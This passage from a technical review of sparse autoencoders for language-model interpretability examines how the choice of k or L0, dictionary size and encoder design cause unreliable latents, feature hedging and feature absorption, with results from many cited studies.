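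A TopK autoencoder could do better than this. For a single cluster, it could have a pair of opposite latents for each of the cluster's d axes, and the encoder could choose different axes for each point. If the points follow a normal distribution and d is large, the largest third of a point's coordinates carry about 80% of its squared length, so k = d/3 would be nearly enough. Training didn't find such a solution, perhaps because one dictionary had to represent five clusters that can't all fit in 128 dimensions without overlapping.

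The pattern also appeared in the small transformer that Hindupur and colleagues trained on an artificial grammar. The grammar's parts of speech occupied different numbers of dimensions, and TopK needed a different k for each to bring the error below 5%.

### What a larger budget does to rare latents

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that raising k, the obvious remedy when it is too small for some tokens, makes some latents less reliable. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 Small with every combination of three dictionary sizes (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents) and three values of k. Researchers usually raise dictionary size and k together, so this design was needed to separate their effects.

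GPT-4o then paraphrased short texts, and the researchers checked that each paraphrase kept the meaning. A latent's sensitivity is the probability that it is active on the paraphrase, given that it is active on the original. Huang and colleagues call a latent rare if it is active on 0.5% to 5% of a separate sample of activations.

| k | Sensitivity of rare latents | Texts with a crowded cutoff |
|---|---|---|
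| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

These are averages over the three dictionary sizes. Dictionary size made little difference, with averages of 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 for the three sizes. Reconstruction improved as k rose, and in the largest dictionary the squared error fell from 1.35 to 0.89.

The table's last column suggests the mechanism. A latent is selected only if its weighted sum is larger than that of the strongest latent left out, and the difference between the two is its margin. If a paraphrase reduces the margin below zero, the latent drops out. A larger k moves the cutoff down among weakly responding latents, whose sums are close together, so a small change can reorder them. A cutoff counts as crowded if the sums of the last latent selected and the first one rejected differ by less than 0.01. For example, a rare latent held the 128th and last place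 for a sentence about the band BIGBANG, with a margin of 0.022. After a paraphrase, it ranked 155th.

Huang and colleagues sorted the latents selected at k = 128 into eight equal groups by margin. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94% were no longer selected after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% in the farthest group. The average over the eight groups is 51%, so paraphrasing replaced about half of the selected latents.

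Increasing k, the number of active latents per token, improves the fit and makes the code less reliable, because the added latents each explain a little more of the activation but are easily displaced by small changes. Strong latents remain reliable, since with the weights held fixed, a latent well above the cutoff at k = 32 is even further above it at k = 128. The latents lost when the wording changes are mostly weak ones that a smaller k would have left out for both wordings. Choosing k by reconstruction error alone therefore tends to produce a code whose weaker entries depend on the wording.

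The measurement has some weaknesses. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of up to 64 tokens into one vector, although the autoencoders had learned to reconstruct individual tokens. These averages seem to behave differently from single tokens, since rare latents that were active on one text were also active on 45% of paraphrases of unrelated texts. The group of rare latents also changes with k, because latents fire more often when k is larger. And some latents may respond to particular words, in which case they should switch off when a paraphrase changes those words.

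The trend is also more reliable than the absolute numbers. The paper reports a rare-latent sensitivity of 0.585 in one table and 0.454 in another for what appear to be the same autoencoders, with 12,288 latents and k = 128. Only the GPT-2 experiment varied k separately from dictionary size.

Latents near a cutoff are fragile in other encoders too. In a public JumpReLU autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, Huang and colleagues found that paraphrasing switched off 62% of the latents closest to their thresholds, compared with 1.5% of those farthest away. Unlike a JumpReLU latent, a TopK latent can also switch off because *other* latents became stronger.

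### Repairing the order at the cutoff

Huang and colleagues tried unsuccessfully to protect latents near the cutoff by training for a wider gap there. The squared error rose from 0.88 to 3.58, and rare latents became less sensitive.

Their own repair concerns only the order of the latents. During training, the autoencoder also receives pairs of texts with the same meaning. For every latent i that is active on the original, the loss gains a penalty proportional to

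max(0, 0.01 − (aᵢ − B))

where aᵢ is the latent's weighted sum on the paraphrase and B is a smooth average of the eight sums just below the paraphrase's cutoff. The penalty is zero once the latent beats that average by 0.01.

On 856 texts not used to choose the method or its settings, the sensitivity of rare latents rose by 8.8 percentage points, from 0.467 to 0.555, while the squared error barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.888. Sensitivity rose by 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B. Huang and colleagues point out that Gemma's cutoff was much less crowded, so there was less to repair.

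A control experiment suggests that the gain on GPT-2 is smaller than it looks. Huang and colleagues measured how often rare latents stayed active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text. The repair raised the rate on true paraphrases from 69.0% to 75.5%, but it also raised the rate on unrelated ones from 45.2% to 50.7%. Most of the improvement on this measure therefore came from latents staying active more often regardless of what the text said. The difference between the two rates, which matters more for interpreting the code, grew by only one percentage point.

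### Letting the number vary

Other designs relax the fixed budget, but each keeps something else fixed.

BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents, and that average is itself hard to choose. It also compares latents across tokens by strength. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, in *Distribution-aware feature selection for SAEs*, call the result an "activation lottery", in which a few very strong latents can displace weaker but more informative ones. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, make the related objection that several strong latents at one token may be redundant, so a high count doesn't show that the token is complex.

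The rule that limits how many features can be active also affects what the dictionary learns. The forum post *BatchTopK*, which first described the method, reports poor results from applying the BatchTopK rule to an autoencoder trained with TopK, and from doing the reverse. So someone who suspects that a fixed k is wrong can't solve the problem by switching the rule after training.

In JumpReLU, every latent that exceeds its threshold is active, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens, such as a comma and a technical term. The loss adds the same penalty λ for each active latent at every token, so training favours an extra latent wherever it reduces the squared error by more than λ. In Bussmann and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every sparsity level. However, when the reconstructions replaced the model's own activations,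 JumpReLU degraded the model's predictions less at all but the sparsest setting.

AdaptiveK predicts a suitable k from the activation. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of 250,000 texts from 0 to 10, on criteria such as vocabulary, sentence structure and density of ideas. They trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the activation at the text's last token. An S-shaped function converts the predicted rating into a k between 20 and 320. In their examples, a text rated 1.2 received 95 latents and one rated 9.6 received 294.

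The probe is a weighted sum, so AdaptiveK assumes the model represents complexity along a direction. Yao and colleagues found some evidence for this on Pythia-70M, where the linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings and a small neural network did only slightly better, at 0.74. Across eight language models, AdaptiveK had lower reconstruction error than seven other kinds of sparse autoencoder at the same L0. But every autoencoder in the comparison was trained on 250,000 activations, while Bussmann and colleagues used a billion.

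It is less clear that AdaptiveK gives a comma fewer latents than a technical term. The ratings describe whole texts, so training encourages the probe to ignore what the last token is. On Gemma 2 9B, k rose only from 267 at the tenth token to 290 at the thousandth, although evidence discussed later suggests that activations spread over more dimensions as a text goes on. The probe also can't determine how many latents a text needs in absolute terms. On Gemma 2 2B, raising the upper limit on k from 320 to 640 roughly doubled the average k, from 214 to 415, and reconstruction improved again.

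SoftSAE replaces the ratings with a small network that learns to set k for each input while the autoencoder trains. A penalty applies when the average k exceeds a chosen target. For image embeddings, as one might expect, the network assigned few latents to a single bird on a plain background and many to crowded scenes or pictures containing text. On Gemma 2 2B, however, SoftSAE did not improve reconstruction. With a target of 40, it used 36.7 latents on average and explained 84.6% of the variance, compared with 85.7% for TopK with k = 40.

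*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of active latents vary between layers but keeps the total fixed for every token. The method applies to cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads from one layer and helps predict the output of a component in that layer and every later one. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the usual TopK rule would activate 10 latents in each layer. Cross-Layer TopK instead pools the latents from all layers and keeps the 360 that contribute most to the output for each token.

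The middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct. When every layer used 10 latents per token, layers 15 to 19 had more than 40% of their variance unexplained, compared with 5% to 12% in the first few layers. Cross-Layer TopK still gives every token 360 latents in total, whether it is a comma or a technical term, but the number can vary by layer. Layer 16 received an average of 14.4 and the last layer 0.9. Average unexplained variance across layers fell slightly, from 27.6% to 27.1%, as 27 layers improved and the last nine got worse. The share of influence on the model's prediction that researchers could trace entirely through latents rose from 57.7% to 61.7%.

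| Method | What can vary | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Which latents are active | Number per token |
| BatchTopK | Number per token | Average number |
| JumpReLU | Number per token | Each latent's threshold; the penalty per active latent |
| AdaptiveK | Number, by predicted complexity of the text | The range of k and the function that sets it |
| SoftSAE | Number, by a learned prediction | Target for the average |
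| Cross-Layer TopK | Number per layer | Total per token |

### The case for TopK

TopK remains common partly because it avoids shrinkage. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which studies reasoning in language models with sparse autoencoders, uses TopK for this reason. JumpReLU also avoids shrinkage, but researchers can't directly set the number of active latents. When Zhuo and colleagues trained a JumpReLU transcoder towards a target of 360 active latents, it ended with 452, because the penalty they used weakens as the number approaches the target. During the last 250 training steps, 41% of its latents never activated, compared with about 3% for the TopK versions.

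Direct control of k also makes experiments cleaner. Huang and colleagues could separate its effect from that of dictionary size only because they could set both. Zhuo and colleagues held dictionary size constant and found that doubling k lowered unexplained variance by about 9%. A fixed k also simplifies computation, because the number of decoder directions each token needs is known in advance. Zhuo and colleagues used this to make each training step 2.9 times as fast.

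A TopK code depends only on the token's own activation, so it works the same way during and after training. BatchTopK needs a threshold after training, with mixed results. The *BatchTopK* post found that using one threshold for all latents slightly improved reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues estimated a separate threshold for each latent in their cross-layer version, and unexplained variance rose from 27.0% to 29.0%. They estimated each threshold only from batches in which the latent had fired. This set the thresholds too high, especially for rare latents, and the average number of active latents fell from 360 to 289.

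Fixing the number of active features may also reduce overall fit very little. In Stępień and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B, TopK and BatchTopK explained the same share of the variance (85.7% with k = 40 and 88.2% with k = 80), though BatchTopK used about 5% fewer latents. An average over all tokens could still hide large differences between tokens. It would do so for the five clusters, where a k that was more than enough for one concept was far too small for another.

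## Correlated features and a sparsity target set too low

Whichever encoder researchers use, they also have to choose an average L0. Papers usually present this as a trade-off in which a lower L0 gives a shorter description but a less accurate reconstruction. This assumes that the latents mean the same thing at any L0, which would make any reasonably low value safe.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this assumption on synthetic activations, which they built from known features to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis. When they set L0 below the average number of features present, the dictionary learned the wrong directions, because its latents mixed features that tend to occur together or tend not to occur together.

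### Why squared error favours mixing

Suppose that features 0 and 1 have perpendicular directions f₀ and f₁, that each has strength 1 when present, and that only one latent may be active at a time. Feature 0 is also present at a fraction p of the tokens where feature 1 is present and feature 1's latent has a value of 1. Feature 0's latent can't be active at these tokens, so the only other source of f₀ in the reconstruction is the decoder's bias, a constant offset that adds b times f₀ at every token.

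If the latent's direction is f₁ + c·f₀, the reconstruction contains b + c of feature 0. The true amount is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the expected squared error along f₀ is

p(1 − b − c)² + (1 − p)(b + c)²

The error is smallest when b + c = p, so the best latent includes c = p − b of feature 0. A correct latent has c = 0, which raises the error by (p − b)².

For a feature that has no active latent, the best constant guess is its overall frequency. If feature 0 is present at 40% of all tokens, b is therefore about 0.4:

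| Feature 0, given feature 1 | p | Best c | Error of the correct latent | Error with the best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than usual | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Equally likely | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Less likely than usual | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The latent represents one feature without mixing in the other only if the two features are independent. Negative mixing may be the more common problem in language, since most topics make most other topics less likely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature.

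They also prove a more general result for TopK autoencoders that have no biases and use the same directions in the encoder and decoder. Suppose that latent i is sometimes active while feature j is present but its latent misses the cutoff. Adding a small amount ε of feature j to latent i then changes the expected error by about

−2ε · P · E[mᵢmⱼ]

where P is the probability of this situation and E[mᵢmⱼ] is the average product of the two features' strengths when it occurs. The change is negative, so the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. This holds whenever some activations contain more than k features. In their numerical example, feature 1 occurs alone in 40% of samples and together with feature 2 in another 40%. A correct latent for feature 1 has an average error of 0.4, while a latent that mixes the two features in a ratio of 6 to 4 has an error of 0.154.

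The theorem explains only positive mixing, because a product of two positive strengths can't be negative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the sign reverses for anti-correlated features, but this requires a bias, which makes p − b negative when feature 0 is rarer than usual alongside feature 1.

### Experiments with known features

The smaller experiment used five features with perpendicular directions in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature was present in 40% of samples, so the true L0, the average number of features present per sample, was 2. Feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

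A BatchTopK autoencoder with L0 set to 2 learned all five directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, so a bad starting point could not explain any errors. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0, but no component of one another's features. When feature 0 was anti-correlated with the others, its component in those latents was negative.

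Stronger correlations produced more mixing, and there was no mixing without correlation. This fits the formula p − b, whereas the theorem without biases would predict some mixing even for independent features, because they sometimes occur together. Mixing also increased as L0 fell, and at an L0 below 1.7 the latents looked almost nothing like the features.

The larger experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The autoencoder recovered every feature when trained with a target L0 of 11. With a target of 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. With a target of 18, many latents were correct but others mixed features.

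Setting L0 too high causes a different problem. With more active latents than active features, many dictionaries can reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the squared error doesn't identify the correct one. The forum post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes this in an earlier model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5. At an L0 of 4, feature 0 spread into all the other latents. At an L0 of 8, most latents were wrong, but without that systematic pattern.

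The post also suggests fixing this by training on the sum of two reconstruction errors, one with a low L0 and one with a high L0. With values of 4 and 8, and 20 times as much weight on the error at 8, the autoencoder recovered all 20 features. This method doesn't require knowing the true L0 exactly, although the two values in the experiment lay on either side of it.

A correct L0 doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder will recover the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four kinds of autoencoder recovered almost none of the true features of a synthetic model, even with settings that matched the model.

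### Why reconstruction plots reject the correct dictionary

Many of the comparisons described earlier, including those that favour BatchTopK or AbsTopK over TopK, rely on plots of reconstruction quality against L0.

To test this method, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an autoencoder from the 50 true directions and limited it to an average of five active latents. Over 100,000 samples, its mean squared error was 4.88. The autoencoder trained at an L0 of 5, whose latents were all mixtures, had an error of 2.73. On a plot of sparsity against reconstruction, the wrong dictionary would therefore look better than the correct one.

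The comparison somewhat favours the trained autoencoder, because the correct one had biases of zero and so could not use a constant to approximate the features it left out. A rough calculation suggests that adding a bias would close about a third of the gap, so mixing still accounts for most of the gap.

The gap was even larger at an L0 of 1 or 2, where the trained autoencoders explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one, although their latents barely resembled the features. A training method that found the true features would explain less variance than these autoencoders until L0 reached about 11. *The Sparsity vs Reconstruction Tradeoff Illusion*, a companion forum post, concludes that there is no real trade-off, since only the true L0 gives the correct features.

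Better reconstruction can also come from overlap between feature directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a synthetic model with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Matching pursuit reconstructed its activations best, but its latents matched the true features poorly. When they increased the overlap between feature directions, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, because it was fitting accidental overlaps. Vompa's good results with matching pursuit on Qwen3-4B should therefore be treated with caution, since nobody knows that model's true features.

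### L0 in language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso next trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, at a wide range of L0 values. Without known features to compare against, they used sparse probing, which trains a classifier on only a few latents and measures how well it detects a concept. Latents that mix features should produce worse classifiers. Across more than 100 tasks, the best results came at an L0 of around 200 in both models.

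Public autoencoders usually have a much lower L0. On Neuronpedia, a website that hosts autoencoders for many models, most of those with a known L0 have fewer than 100 active latents on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, in the middle of the model, is 200 to 250.

These figures are less certain than the synthetic results. At layer 12, average F1 scores ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84, so the latents remained usable as classifiers even when L0 was badly chosen. The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an autoencoder only 25 latents for the 50 synthetic features, its latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were present on average. A public autoencoder with fewer than 32,768 latents may therefore have a correct L0 below 200.

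Huang and colleagues found that raising L0 made rare latents less reliable under paraphrasing, but a higher L0 may still give the dictionary better directions.

The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a model may merge correlated features. A dictionary that gives them a single direction would then describe the model correctly, even though it would not match a list of the concepts in the data. The synthetic experiments rule this out because the experimenters gave every feature its own direction.

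If the mixing does come from the autoencoder, it affects steering. Strengthening a latent that contains parts of many features pushes the model towards combinations that never occurred in training, such as a token that is a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once. A negative component may be worse, since the reverse of a feature's direction may not represent anything. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this helps explain why steering with sparse autoencoders is often disappointing.

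### Finding L0 from the dictionary

Probing needs labelled examples, which may not exist for a model trained on data such as biological data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose a measure that uses only the dictionary. It is the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. A similarity of 0 means two directions are perpendicular, and 1 means they lie along the same line.

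Correct latents for perpendicular features have a cosine similarity of 0. If one common feature is mixed into many latents, those latents share a component and their similarity rises. Suppose latents i and j have length 1 and contain amounts γᵢ and γⱼ of the same extra feature. Their cosine similarity is γᵢγⱼ, so two latents that each contain 0.2 of it have a similarity of 0.04. The measure uses absolute values, so negative mixing raises it too.

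In the model with 50 features, the measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11. This remained roughly true when the experimenters squeezed the features into 40 dimensions, which forced their directions to overlap. In Llama 3.2 1B, the measure had a clear minimum. In an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a wide range above that, and its minimum fell within this flat range. In both models, probing worked best near the bend, just above the values of L0 where similarity began to climb.

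Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low, not for locating an exact optimum. It agrees less well with probing results when L0 is high, and using it requires training a series of autoencoders. They tried adjusting L0 automatically during training instead, which worked on synthetic data but needed a lot of manual tuning on language models.

The measure also relies on the assumption that the correct directions are nearly perpendicular. If a model stores related features along similar directions, some directions in a correct dictionary will also be similar, so the dictionary with the lowest value may not be the best one.

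### Too high for some latents and too low for others

A single L0 may not suit every latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly each latent's decoder direction aligned with ordinary activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features are absent from any given token, so a latent that represents one feature should usually have an alignment near zero, while a latent that mixes several will often have a large positive or negative one.

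At L0s of 10 and 2,000, the values were widely spread, which suggests a lot of mixing. At 200, they were concentrated near zero. At 750, the central peak was even narrower, but there was also a large group of values above 10. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso interpret this to mean that 750 was still too low for some latents, which had become cleaner, and already too high for others, which had begun to mix features.

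This could happen because different features may need different cutoffs, which BatchTopK doesn't allow. JumpReLU does, and at high L0 its latents did much better than BatchTopK's in probing. In the synthetic model, JumpReLU autoencoders also settled near the true L0 over a wide range of sparsity penalties. The evidence for this explanation is indirect because the two methods also train their thresholds differently.

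### Dictionaries with too few latents

A dictionary that is too small can also leave an autoencoder with too few latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had already shown in *Feature Hedging* that small dictionaries mix correlated features, an effect they called feature hedging. *Sparse but Wrong* treats the effect of a low L0 as another form of feature hedging.

Their simplest experiment had two perpendicular features and an autoencoder with a single latent. The latent tracked feature 1, which was present in 25% of samples. When feature 2 was independent of feature 1 and present in 20% of samples, the latent contained only feature 1, and the decoder bias contained 0.2 of feature 2, which is the constant guess b in the derivation above. When feature 2 occurred only alongside feature 1, the latent contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1.

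With weaker correlations, the result depended on the sign of the correlation. In one version, feature 2 was present in 20% of samples with feature 1 and 10% of those without it. The latent mixed in a positive amount of feature 2 under a weak L1 penalty, but not under a penalty 100 times as strong. Positive mixing makes the latent activate when only feature 2 is present, which adds to the penalty. With the two probabilities swapped, the latent mixed in a negative amount of feature 2. A stronger penalty didn't prevent this, because negative mixing doesn't make the latent active more often. In both versions, an autoencoder with two latents learned both features correctly, so the shortage of latents had caused the mixing.

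Researchers can look for hedging in a language model by enlarging the dictionary. If an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the old one. Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained both the original and enlarged versions on another 250 million. They measured how far the old latents' decoder directions moved along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the movement along random directions.

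They did this for dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was above zero at every size and much greater in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. L0 had only a minor effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict *Sparse but Wrong*, because the measure detects only mixing that extra latents remove, so it could miss mixing that comes from a low L0.

*Feature Hedging*, an earlier forum post with the same main title as the paper, gives a more concrete figure for Gemma 2 2B. As a dictionary grew from 64 to 512 latents, 40% to 50% of the change in the old latents lay in the space spanned by each new group of 64, compared with about 2% for 64 random directions. In another test, Chanin and colleagues added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to respond to stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML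 attribute used in those links.

### Attempts to reduce the mixing

The post attributes hedging to the squared error, which is minimized by guessing the average of an uncertain quantity. If the loss used the length of the error without squaring it, the best guess in the example at the start of this section would be the more likely value. A feature present less than half the time would then contribute nothing to the guess, so the latent would not include any of it.

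The post's "snap loss" starts training with the squared error and later switches to the unsquared length of the error. It removed hedging from the simplest synthetic models but failed when correlations were strong. On language-model activations, it did not noticeably change reconstruction or the results on a set of standard tests.

Chanin and colleagues also studied Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside a large one and train each to reconstruct the activation by itself. This is meant to prevent absorption, where a specific latent switches off a more general one, but the small inner dictionaries are prone to hedging. Giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved results on sparse probing and some other tests over both equal weights and an ordinary autoencoder. However, larger weights on the inner levels did better on a test of removing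 spurious concepts.

*SynthSAEBench* tests autoencoders on a larger synthetic model, whose 16,384 features include correlated groups and hierarchies. An average of 34 features are present at a time, and the autoencoders have only 4,096 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of autoencoder with L0 between 15 and 45. The best, a Matryoshka design, detected the true features with an average F1 of about 0.88, still short of the 0.974 reached by linear probes trained with labels. At higher L0, latents missed fewer occurrences of their features but gave more false alarms. Stronger correlations improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1.

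## Feature absorption and the word "short"

Two features are most strongly correlated when one implies the other. For example, every "short" token starts with S, but most tokens that start with S are not "short". Researchers call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child. Sparse autoencoders often mishandle such pairs even when they have enough latents for both. The parent's latent stays inactive when the child is present, and the child's latent carries the parent's direction instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this effect feature absorption.

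### Latents 6510 and 1085

The paper's main example comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models. The autoencoder in the example has about 16,000 latents and an average L0 of 59, and was trained on activations from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Its latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt containing several such tokens, it was active on all of them except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word such as "SHORT", was active on that token instead.

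The model's activation at "short" contains the information that the word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter, and the S probe classified "short" correctly. The probe's weights also give a direction for "starts with S". The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with that S direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

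To test whether this component affects the model's output, they prompted the model with the first letters of a few words and then asked for the first letter of another. They scored each answer by the logit of the correct letter (the model's raw score for it, before conversion to a probability) minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. They then ablated latents one at a time, setting each to zero and measuring how far the score fell. On "short", ablating latent 1085 lowered the score by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by much less than 0.5.

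The model was using latent 1085's S component, the part of its direction that lies along the probe's direction, and not something else the latent represents about the word. In a second ablation, Chanin and colleagues removed that component from the latent's direction and ablated only what remained, which had no significant effect.

### Why training favours the hole

Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The word's activation is f₁ + f₂, and the activation of any other S word contains f₁ without f₂. A dictionary can either keep the two directions separate or merge them in the latent for "short":

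| Decoder directions | Code for "short" | L0 | L1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ and f₂ | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 | (0, 1.41) | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct "short" exactly and represent f₁ alone with the code (1, 0). The merged dictionary therefore has a lower sparsity penalty for "short" and is no worse for other words. It never adds f₁ where it doesn't belong, because "short" always starts with S.

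A one-layer encoder can produce this pattern. If the parent latent's encoder row is f₁ − f₂, its weighted sum is 1 for other S words and 0 for "short". Its decoder direction is still f₁, so someone who examined only the decoder would see nothing wrong.

Chanin and colleagues also proved that training can move towards absorption gradually. They gave the parent latent the encoder row f₁ − δf₂ and the child latent the decoder direction f₂ + δf₁, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction is exact for every δ, while the L1 penalty for "short" is 2 − δ, so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss. The penalty falls to 1 in their proof because they let the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1. With its length fixed at 1, the penalty is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls steadily, but only to 1.41.

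### Four features in a toy model

The same paper tested this on four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space, using an autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty. Feature 0 was present in 25% of samples and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned all four correctly.

Chanin and colleagues then made feature 1 occur only alongside feature 0, still in 5% of samples. The latent for feature 0 stopped activating whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction of feature 1's latent became a mixture of the two features' directions. Features 2 and 3, still independent, kept clean latents. The dictionary had a latent for every feature, so this was not feature hedging caused by too few latents.

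Less tidy data produced partial absorption. In one version, the strength of feature 0 varied. When that strength was 1, feature 0's latent had a value of 1 if feature 0 was alone but only 0.22 if feature 1 was also present. When the strength was 0.75 and feature 1 was present, the latent was off. The merged latent can't adjust the two features' strengths separately, so feature 0's latent stays weakly active to correct the total. In another version, feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of cases, and feature 0's latent fell only to 0.67 when both were present.

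Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty but limits the average number of active latents per sample to k. Representing two features with one latent allows another latent to be active, which reduces the error. This experiment had 12 features and k = 2, but the stated probabilities imply an average of 2.14 active features per sample. Setting k slightly below this average may have contributed to the mixing of features.

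### Splitting without a hole

Absorption is a form of feature splitting, but other forms are less harmful. In a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 0, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Each latent fits a simple description, and together they cover the letter. A classifier using both had an F1 about 0.08 higher than one using only the better latent. Someone who wants to detect the letter can find both latents and combine them.

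After absorption, the parent latent fails to fire on some words that its apparent description covers, and the description doesn't indicate which ones. Accounting for these exceptions would require finding the latent for "short" and for every other word where the same thing happens.

Even ordinary splitting can lose the general concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. No latent then represents punctuation in general, though that may be the category that affects the model's behaviour.

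### How often it happens

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues first identify the main latents for each letter. They start with the best single latent and count another as part of a split if adding it raises the classifier's F1 by more than 0.03. They then collect tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents is active, and estimate the effect of ablating every other latent. A token counts as a case of absorption if two conditions hold:

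- The latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's direction.
- Its effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of such tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

This method undercounts absorption because it misses cases where several latents share the parent's direction or where the main latent remains weakly active. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. In later layers, the model has already copied the letter from the word to the position where it gives the answer, so ablating latents at the word has little effect.

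Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested. These included hundreds from Gemma Scope, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each, and a smaller number they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate was higher for larger dictionaries and for lower L0, with no clear pattern across layers.

The letter latents did not match the linear probes at any L0 tested. At low L0, they rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many right ones, and at high L0 the reverse was true. In the first half of the model, average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50, far below the roughly 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated from other tasks. The best L0 also differed between letters.

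In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) measured first-letter absorption in GPT-2 Small at several dictionary sizes. They measured full absorption as the share of cases in which all of a letter's main latents fall below a threshold while another latent accounts for much of the letter's representation.

| Latents | TopK, L0 60 | TopK, L0 120 | TopK, L0 240 | BatchTopK, L0 60 | BatchTopK, L0 120 | BatchTopK, L0 240 |
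|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | 17.0% | 14.5% | 11.1% | 20.7% | 28.8% | 32.6% |
| 24,576 | 22.0% | 22.8% | 17.8% | 14.8% | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| 49,152 | 25.5% | 17.9% | 16.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% | 33.6% |

The TopK results roughly follow the Gemma Scope pattern, with less absorption at high L0. But for BatchTopK, absorption was highest at the highest L0 in all three dictionaries, so raising L0 does not reliably reduce absorption.

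### From first letters to deception

First letters are convenient for this research because researchers know the correct answer for every token and can count what a latent misses. They are also close to a worst case, because a token always implies its first letter and a large dictionary has latents for many individual words, any of which can absorb the letter's direction. The measured rates therefore can't be applied to concepts that no particular word implies.

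Absorption also occurs outside spelling. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An autoencoder with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an autoencoder with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. Dalili and Mahdavi also found absorption in ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colours. But specific words identify the members of these families too, so these concepts are more like first letters than like deception.

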